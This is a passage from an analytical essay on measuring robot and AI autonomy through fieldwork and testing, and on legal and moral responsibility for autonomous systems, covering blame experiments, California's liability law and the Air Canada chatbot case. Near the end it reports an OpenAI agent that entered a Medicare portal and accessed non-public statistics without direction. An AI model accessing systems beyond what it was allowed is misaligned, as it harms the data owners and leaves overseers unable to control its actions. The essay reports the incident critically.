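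Gray and Suri acknowledge that they never saw the photo checks in their Uber example. Their figure of one check in every 100 pickups can't have come from a checker's experience, since checkers don't see the 99 pickups that go unchecked. Tubaro and colleagues likewise took the rate for Google Duplex from a newspaper and the rate for Julie Desk from the company. A field study can report a good statistic that it didn't produce, so it's worth checking where the figure came from.

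If fieldworkers learn how many people are on a shift, they can still put an upper limit on how much help those people give, as Waymo's staffing figures do for remote assistance. Companies could supply better numbers, but Tubaro and colleagues found the leaders and staff of AI companies "often unwilling or unable to disclose their use of human workers". The workers may not be free to talk either. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* describes non-disclosure agreements so strict that they can stop content moderators from seeing an independent doctor. We can't infer from this secrecy whether people step in often or rarely.

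### One laboratory, one platform, one decade

Researchers can study only the workers and workplaces they can reach. Pew Research Center says it had no ideal way to draw a random sample of US Mechanical Turk workers because their information is private, so it posted its survey on the site and took as many responses as it could get. The French questionnaire could similarly reach only people who were then taking tasks on Foule Factory. Samples like these can reveal many kinds of data work, but they can't reliably show what share of the total each kind makes up.

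A robotics laboratory is an even more selective place to study autonomy, because its engineers spend their days on robots that don't work properly yet. Observing one can teach a researcher a great deal about how robots fail, but not how many robots elsewhere work on their own. Xu and Hauser acknowledge that studying one academic laboratory limits the range of voices in their paper. Just Tech's essay is less cautious and concludes that the machine autonomy in headlines isn't real. Its evidence comes from the laboratory, some conference demonstrations, news coverage of Waymo, and Gray and Suri's book.

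Xu and Hauser's definition of autonomy also affects their conclusion. They treat autonomy as something people and robots produce together, not simply as an attribute of a technology. Ramirez-Nethersole (2026) takes a similar view of a care robot, whose autonomy is "negotiated, and (sometimes) achieved" within particular arrangements of people and machines. This approach helps researchers notice work that engineers overlook. But anyone who defines autonomy as a joint product will find people behind every autonomous machine, even one that needed no help all week, so that part of the conclusion comes from the definition rather than the field notes.

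Field data also gets old. The maps of Mechanical Turk workers in *Ghost Work* (2019) use locations that people reported between March and May 2014. Joan's account of her pay is still good evidence of what she earned at the time, but Gray and Suri's statements about software go out of date faster. They wrote that content filters couldn't always tell a thumb from a penis, let alone hate speech from sarcasm. Finding out whether that is still true requires testing a current filter.

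Careful fieldworkers can also be wrong about a machine they haven't studied. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without human games, but Gray and Suri write that it played against AlphaGo and absorbed AlphaGo's experience, including what AlphaGo had learned from human games. The mistake matters because AlphaGo Zero is the best-known case of learning without human examples. They couldn't have discovered the mistake through the 200 interviews, since the workers had nothing to do with training the program.

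Some later writers use field evidence for claims it doesn't support. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* has survey data on pay, education and contracts in India and Kenya. For its claim that driverless cars depend deeply on human intervention, it cites other literature, including a simulator study of remotely operated heavy vehicles. A simulator can show how well remote operators cope, but not how often robotaxis on real streets need them. Williams and Miceli treat the 40% of European AI start-ups that showed no evidence of AI as a sign of how common hidden human labor is. They cite Tubaro and colleagues, who reported the figure without saying that people did the work at every one of those companies.

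### Evidence to fit the question

Many of these difficulties go away if researchers choose the evidence after deciding exactly what they want to know:

| Question | Evidence that fits | What fieldwork can add |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone secretly work on this product? | Interviews, site visits and pay records | Often the answer itself |
| How often do people step in? | A log of every task, with or without help | Kinds of help that the log should count |
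| How much did a set of labels improve the model? | Training runs with and without those labels | What the workers did and under what instructions |
| What can the system do alone? | Tests in which nobody assists it | A list of supports to take away |
| How long does it last without upkeep? | Repair and retraining records | Who does the repairs and what they involve |
| Do viewers think it is unaided? | A survey of viewers | What the presenters said and hid |

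The entries in the middle column also have weaknesses. An intervention log is only as reliable as its definition of an intervention. Kala, who works for UHRS from her bedroom in Bangalore, once called in her two teenage sons to help her decide whether a phrase was adult content. They decided it wasn't, and she clicked "no". A record of that click would show one worker making the decision, while a visitor to the house would have seen three people make it.

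This kind of help turned out to be common. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016) found that people on these platforms help one another with administration and with finding well-paid tasks, and so aren't the "independent, autonomous workers they are often assumed to be". The team hadn't planned to study this and, according to Microsoft Research, wrote that it "never would have measured task sharing" without the interviews. Engineers who want to count how often people help an AI system could likewise spend a week with the helpers before deciding what to log.

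The finding about workers also shows why the type of help matters. A friend who tells Kala about a well-paid batch of tasks helps her earn money, but Kala still does the tasks herself. Her sons, by contrast, did part of the task. A tip from a friend doesn't show that Kala never works on her own, and judgments about an AI system's autonomy should likewise consider what kind of help people gave it.

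### What a test leaves out

Fieldworkers are well placed to notice what tests of a machine's abilities can miss. In one session, Xu and Hauser watched the robot Dra run new code meant to let it pick up a hammer-like object and put it in a box by itself. The engineers had put bright tape on the floor and the table so that the robot and the hammer would always start in the right places. One engineer pressed his feet against the robot's heels because the code didn't keep it steady. Another held on to the robot and kept a hand ready on its tether.

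A score sheet that recorded only "hammer in box: yes" would leave all of this out. The code determined the arm's movements, so Dra had some operational autonomy in grabbing the hammer, but much less in the whole job, which included staying upright. The tape is a different kind of support, since nobody has to handle it once the test starts. It matters when the robot moves to a kitchen where people leave hammers in different places.

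A robot can depend even more on its surroundings in a demonstration. Before Dra cooked its ramen, engineers opened the packet and replaced the small foil sachet of seasoning with a plastic bottle that the robot could grip. They also poured the water themselves because a spill might have damaged the robot. A task that engineers remove in advance never counts as a failure, so a robot can have a perfect record if everything it can't do is left out.

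Software tests can hide similar preparation. METR gives its agents self-contained tasks. In an office, someone may first have to find the right files, remove outdated copies and explain which of two conflicting instructions to follow. If an employee spends an hour on this before the agent starts, the agent's log will not include that hour.

Failures can also go unreported. Most attempts in the laboratory failed, and Just Tech's essay reports that the team didn't think this was worth mentioning to outsiders. A film of one success reveals little about how reliable a robot is. If a robot succeeds in only 2% of attempts and the team makes 100, the chance of filming at least one success is about 87%. A properly run test counts the failures, as METR does when it gives an agent the same task several times. But testers also have to decide how to treat attempts that somebody stopped. The engineers,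 who had been touching Dra to check whether it was overheating, ended one session because its posture was off. If they left out every run they stopped before it failed, the robot would look more reliable than it was.

Repair is the easiest thing for a test to miss, because testing normally begins once the machine is working. Engineers measure what the test leaves out as availability, the share of time that a machine is fit for use:

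availability = *U* ÷ (*U* + *R*)

Here *U* is the average time the robot runs between breakdowns and *R* is the average time a repair takes. According to the essay, a senior roboticist said one repair would take at least ten hours. If the robot ran for 30 hours between breakdowns (an invented figure), its availability would be 75% with ten-hour repairs and 27% with repairs of 80 hours, or two working weeks. It could score equally well on a bottle-opening test in both cases, but a hospital that bought it would notice the difference within a month.

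Even availability does not measure the skill that repair takes. One engineer recalled that the team spent about two hours on a stripped screw and still failed to fix it. Repairers sometimes introduced new faults and had to take everything apart again. A buyer who knew only the robot's average repair time might assume that any technician could repair it, but here the people who could were the ones who had built it.

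Fieldworkers and testers could use each other's results more directly. Xu and Hauser's notes on the hammer session in effect list the supports Dra had, and engineers could repeat the test many times, removing one support at a time. If Dra still gets the hammer into the box when no engineer braces its heels, the bracing was only a precaution. If it falls over in nine attempts out of ten, it depends on a person at run time, even if the code controls its arm well.

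## Autonomy claims and who is held responsible

Suppose the robot Dra falls during the hammer test and breaks a visitor's foot. An engineer measuring its autonomy would ask whether anyone was bracing its heels, while the visitor would ask who will pay the hospital bill. Many labor critics care more about the visitor's question. They object to the word "autonomous" mainly because they think it helps a machine's owners avoid responsibility for harm and hides the workers who deserve credit when the machine succeeds.

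### How the word could shift blame

In Just Tech's essay on the robotics lab, Miller warns that people who treat autonomous systems as independent agents "mislocate responsibility when they cause harm". Her reasoning about blame and credit goes roughly like this:

1. Companies describe a machine as autonomous, and the public comes to think of it as acting independently.
2. People blame or praise whoever they think acted.
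3. So when the machine does harm, they blame it and overlook the company.
4. When it succeeds, they overlook the workers, and the company collects the credit.
5. But the machine's behavior comes from people's work.
6. So calling the machine autonomous puts blame and credit in the wrong place.

Steps 3 and 4 are in tension. If the public saw the machine as separate from the company, the company should lose credit for its successes as well as blame for its failures. Critics can reply that companies try to claim the credit and avoid the blame, saying "our robot" at the product launch and "the robot did it" after the accident. That is plausible, but a court can reject the second description when the company profits from the first.

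The essay has little evidence that blame has shifted. Miller mentions that a Waymo car struck a child near a school weeks before the company testified to the Senate about its remote helpers, and that lawmakers then asked who bears responsibility for such harm. Their questions suggest they wanted to hold someone other than the car responsible, and Miller doesn't describe Waymo blaming the car.

The argument also combines three questions: what the machine did without help, who should answer for what it did, and who deserves pay and credit for its abilities. Step 5 is relevant to the third question. Answering the first doesn't settle the second, because the laboratory may owe the visitor money even if nobody was touching Dra when it fell.

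### Agency as something people attribute

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to animals or machines, by treating them as answerable for what they do. They reject the idea that agency is a property a model has more or less of.

Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s, looking at two components of agency, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means that an agent can control and plan its behavior and foresee how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent, recognize its right to do something, or hold it to a duty. All six definitions included some flexibility, but only one included any accountability.

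Timaite and Castelle suggest asking people who use AI agents today whether they would blame an agent for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one in return. If these questions sound absurd, the agent lacks agency in their sense. They also point out that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that AI agents do have agency, since this can shift blame onto the model. If the law ever recognized AI agents as persons, companies could use that to avoid liability, which Timaite and Castelle call "agency washing". They think such recognition is unlikely in the near future.

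This is a good account of accountability. Whether a 16-year-old may sign a lease depends on what other people have agreed to recognize, and examining her brain wouldn't settle it. But operational autonomy doesn't depend on recognition. Claude would still have translated many of Bun's files without help even if everyone stopped calling it an agent.

The attribution view also creates a problem for critics who adopt it. If agency is whatever people attribute, people who treat a chatbot as an agent aren't making a factual mistake. Timaite and Castelle accept this, writing that language models are agents for the researchers who ascribe qualities such as scheming to them. These critics would therefore have to argue that the attribution is unfair or harmful, rather than argue, as Miller does, that machine autonomy isn't real.

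### Whom people blame for a bank robbery

Researchers can test whether describing a machine as more autonomous makes people blame it more. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments in which participants read a short fictional report about a hacked bank. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. The first experiment had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each. All were adults in the UK or US who took part through Prolific, a website that pays people small sums to answer questionnaires.

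The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, a "malicious user" tells the AI to get money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank. In another, the user asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses theft. In the last, the user mentions wanting funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides to seek money and influence.

The fourth experiment added a developer to the first two versions. When the user orders the theft, the developer has already found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but has released it anyway. When the AI chooses theft, the developer has failed to test it properly, and the user has gone grocery shopping and left it unsupervised. These are the average blame ratings:

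| What participants read | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the theft | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| User asks for money; AI chooses theft | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| AI chooses both the goal and the theft | 49 | 73 | Not mentioned |
| User orders the theft; developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses theft; developer didn't test properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

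When the AI chose the theft, the user's blame rating fell by 37 points and the AI's rose by 27 (1.36 and 0.86 standard deviations), both large effects. But giving the AI more autonomy by letting it choose the goal too changed each rating by less than a point. Ratings of causation followed the same pattern.

Autonomy may not explain even the first shift, because the user's conduct also changed. He ordered a crime in one version and made an innocent request in the other. The third experiment, in which an AI instructed a man, suggests that this difference matters. The AI's blame rating fell from 57 to 26 when it asked for money without mentioning theft, so people seem to blame both humans and AIs less when their instructions are vague. The man who then chose theft received a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice.

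The developer's blame ratings, which are the most relevant to labor critics, stayed high. The difference between 78 and 82 could be due to chance. When the AI chose the theft, participants blamed the developer more than the AI. Mentioning the developer also reduced the user's blame from 50 to 36 but had no significant effect on the AI's. So greater autonomy shifted at least some blame away from the user, but the experiments found no shift away from the developer.

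However, participants could blame the developer only when the report mentioned it. This supports a milder version of the critics' complaint, that a company may benefit more from being left out of the story than from having its machine called autonomous. Johnson and Verdicchio call a similar omission "sociotechnical blindness." The developer was at fault both times, so the results don't show how people would treat a careful developer, and none of the reports mentioned data workers.

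Other evidence is more favorable to the critics. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo, which found that seeing a mind in an AI led people to blame it more and hold the human less accountable. A more direct test would keep the accident and the company's conduct the same and change only whether the report calls the machine "autonomous" or "a software tool".

Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the "responsibility gap" that Matthias warned about. But a survey of whom people blame can't settle whom we can reasonably blame, which was the subject of Matthias's argument.

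### Liability for what nobody ordered

At least one company has tried to blame its AI in a legal dispute. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could pay full fare to fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterward. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about $812. *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California lawmakers by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, recounts the case and reports finding no examples of defendants succeeding with such a defense.

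California has since barred people and companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that it "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). According to the law firm Baker Botts, the law's effective date is 1 January 2026. Several labor groups, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, supported the bill. The law rules out this defense whether or not the AI acted autonomously, so labor critics can get much of the accountability they want without first proving that autonomy is an illusion.

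Business groups feared that the law would stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence, and the final text allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. This leaves a way around the ban on arguing that the AI acted by itself, because a developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. That argument becomes more believable as systems act more independently.

That defense has some support in moral philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility require that a person have some control over the outcome, be able to consider the possible consequences, and be free to act otherwise. The developer of an unpredictable agent may not foresee a particular break-in, but a company that knows its agent is unpredictable can foresee that it may do something harmful.

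Many legal systems can hold one party liable for what another did. An employer may have to pay when a delivery driver hits a parked car, even though nobody told the driver to do it, and a dog's owner may have to pay when the dog bites someone. Being liable doesn't imply that the employer or owner performed the act. Similarly, a developer could be liable for what its agent did even if the developer didn't direct it.

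The comparison with employees has limits. A person injured by a company's driver may be able to sue the driver as well as the company, but an AI agent has no money of its own. That strengthens the case for making a company pay, but it may be unclear which company. A driver usually works for one employer at a time, whereas an agent may have a developer, a business that modified it and a user who gave it the task. California's law stops all three from blaming the AI, but the provision has no rule for dividing damages among them. Employers can also sometimes avoid liability by showing that a worker was off on private business. An AI agent has no private business, so that defense makes little sense for it, even when it strays far from its task.

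Dogs differ from AI agents in other ways. A dog's owner may have had little influence on its temperament but can get to know it well. A developer has much more influence on how a model behaves but may not know what a customer is doing with it. A bad-tempered dog threatens only the people near it, while a flaw in a model can cause harm wherever someone runs a copy.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders use dogs to make a different point, that artificial agents can be accountable for harm without being morally responsible. People can correct a dog that damages property, and they can modify or delete a program that behaves badly. Deborah Johnson objects that treating programs as moral agents draws attention away from the people who create and use them. Her objection seems right where compensation is concerned. Deleting a faulty agent may prevent the next accident, but someone still has to pay for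 the last one. (Whether a designed agent could itself be morally responsible is a separate dispute.)

### OpenAI answers in Sydney

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics in a portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologized at the start of his appearance before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

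Kwon said OpenAI's models had accessed government websites in ways nobody had directed, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, which cites the Guardian. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that OpenAI also linked the incident to a new kind of threat from AI that can act autonomously. But Kwon didn't use the agent's autonomy to excuse the company from answering for the breach. He said it "should not have happened" and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

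Much of Kwon's apology concerned decisions people had made. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explains that staff had been thinking of the breach as "a technical situation". The agent got into the portal without being told to, but employees were responsible for the delay in reporting it, so an investigator would need to examine the two failures separately.

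An apology is also much less than legal liability. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon also suggested that Australian organizations invest more in protecting their websites. That may be sensible, but they would then be paying part of the cost of other companies' agents. OpenAI's apology shows that a company can describe an agent's conduct as undirected and still accept responsibility for it. It doesn't show that companies will usually do so, because OpenAI was under political pressure and wanted to repair its relationship with the government.

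### Pay, credit and blame

Data workers can deserve pay and credit for a system that no longer needs them, just as a translator is owed her fee and her name on the title page even though she has no part in the reading of her book. Workers can also receive pay without credit, or credit without fair pay. A ghostwriter may earn a good fee and get no public credit, and a company could name all its annotators and still pay them badly.

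Workers can also deserve credit without deserving blame. Miller ends her essay with "The robot didn't do that. We did." She is writing about success, but read literally, her line implies that the same "we" broke the visitor's foot. Critics presumably don't want a rater in Nairobi to share the blame for every harm that a chatbot causes, and the rater usually doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility. Someone who doesn't know what system their labels will train can improve its skills, but has little chance to foresee the harm it might do and no say over its release. A remote helper who wrongly tells a car that a school bus isn't loading is a harder case, because the helper knows what the answer is for.

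Pointing out everyone who contributed to a machine can make it harder to decide who should answer for it. Philosophers call this the problem of "many hands". In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing and poor follow-up of accident reports. Leveson and Turner, who investigated the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

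Carro and Lagnado's fifth experiment produced a similar effect. When the report described the AI as a language model plus a separate tool that carried out its plans, the blame assigned to the user fell from 50 to 28 in the version where the AI chose theft, although the user's actions were the same. A company facing a lawsuit might therefore welcome a long list of contributors. Critics can still insist on recognition for all of them, as long as they also identify who had the authority to release, restrict or shut down the machine.

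Critics also take a risk if they base their argument for better pay on a machine's need for human help, because that argument weakens whenever the machine improves. If a company owes a content moderator counseling for the videos she had to watch, it still owes her that counseling after the filter she helped train can run without human help.
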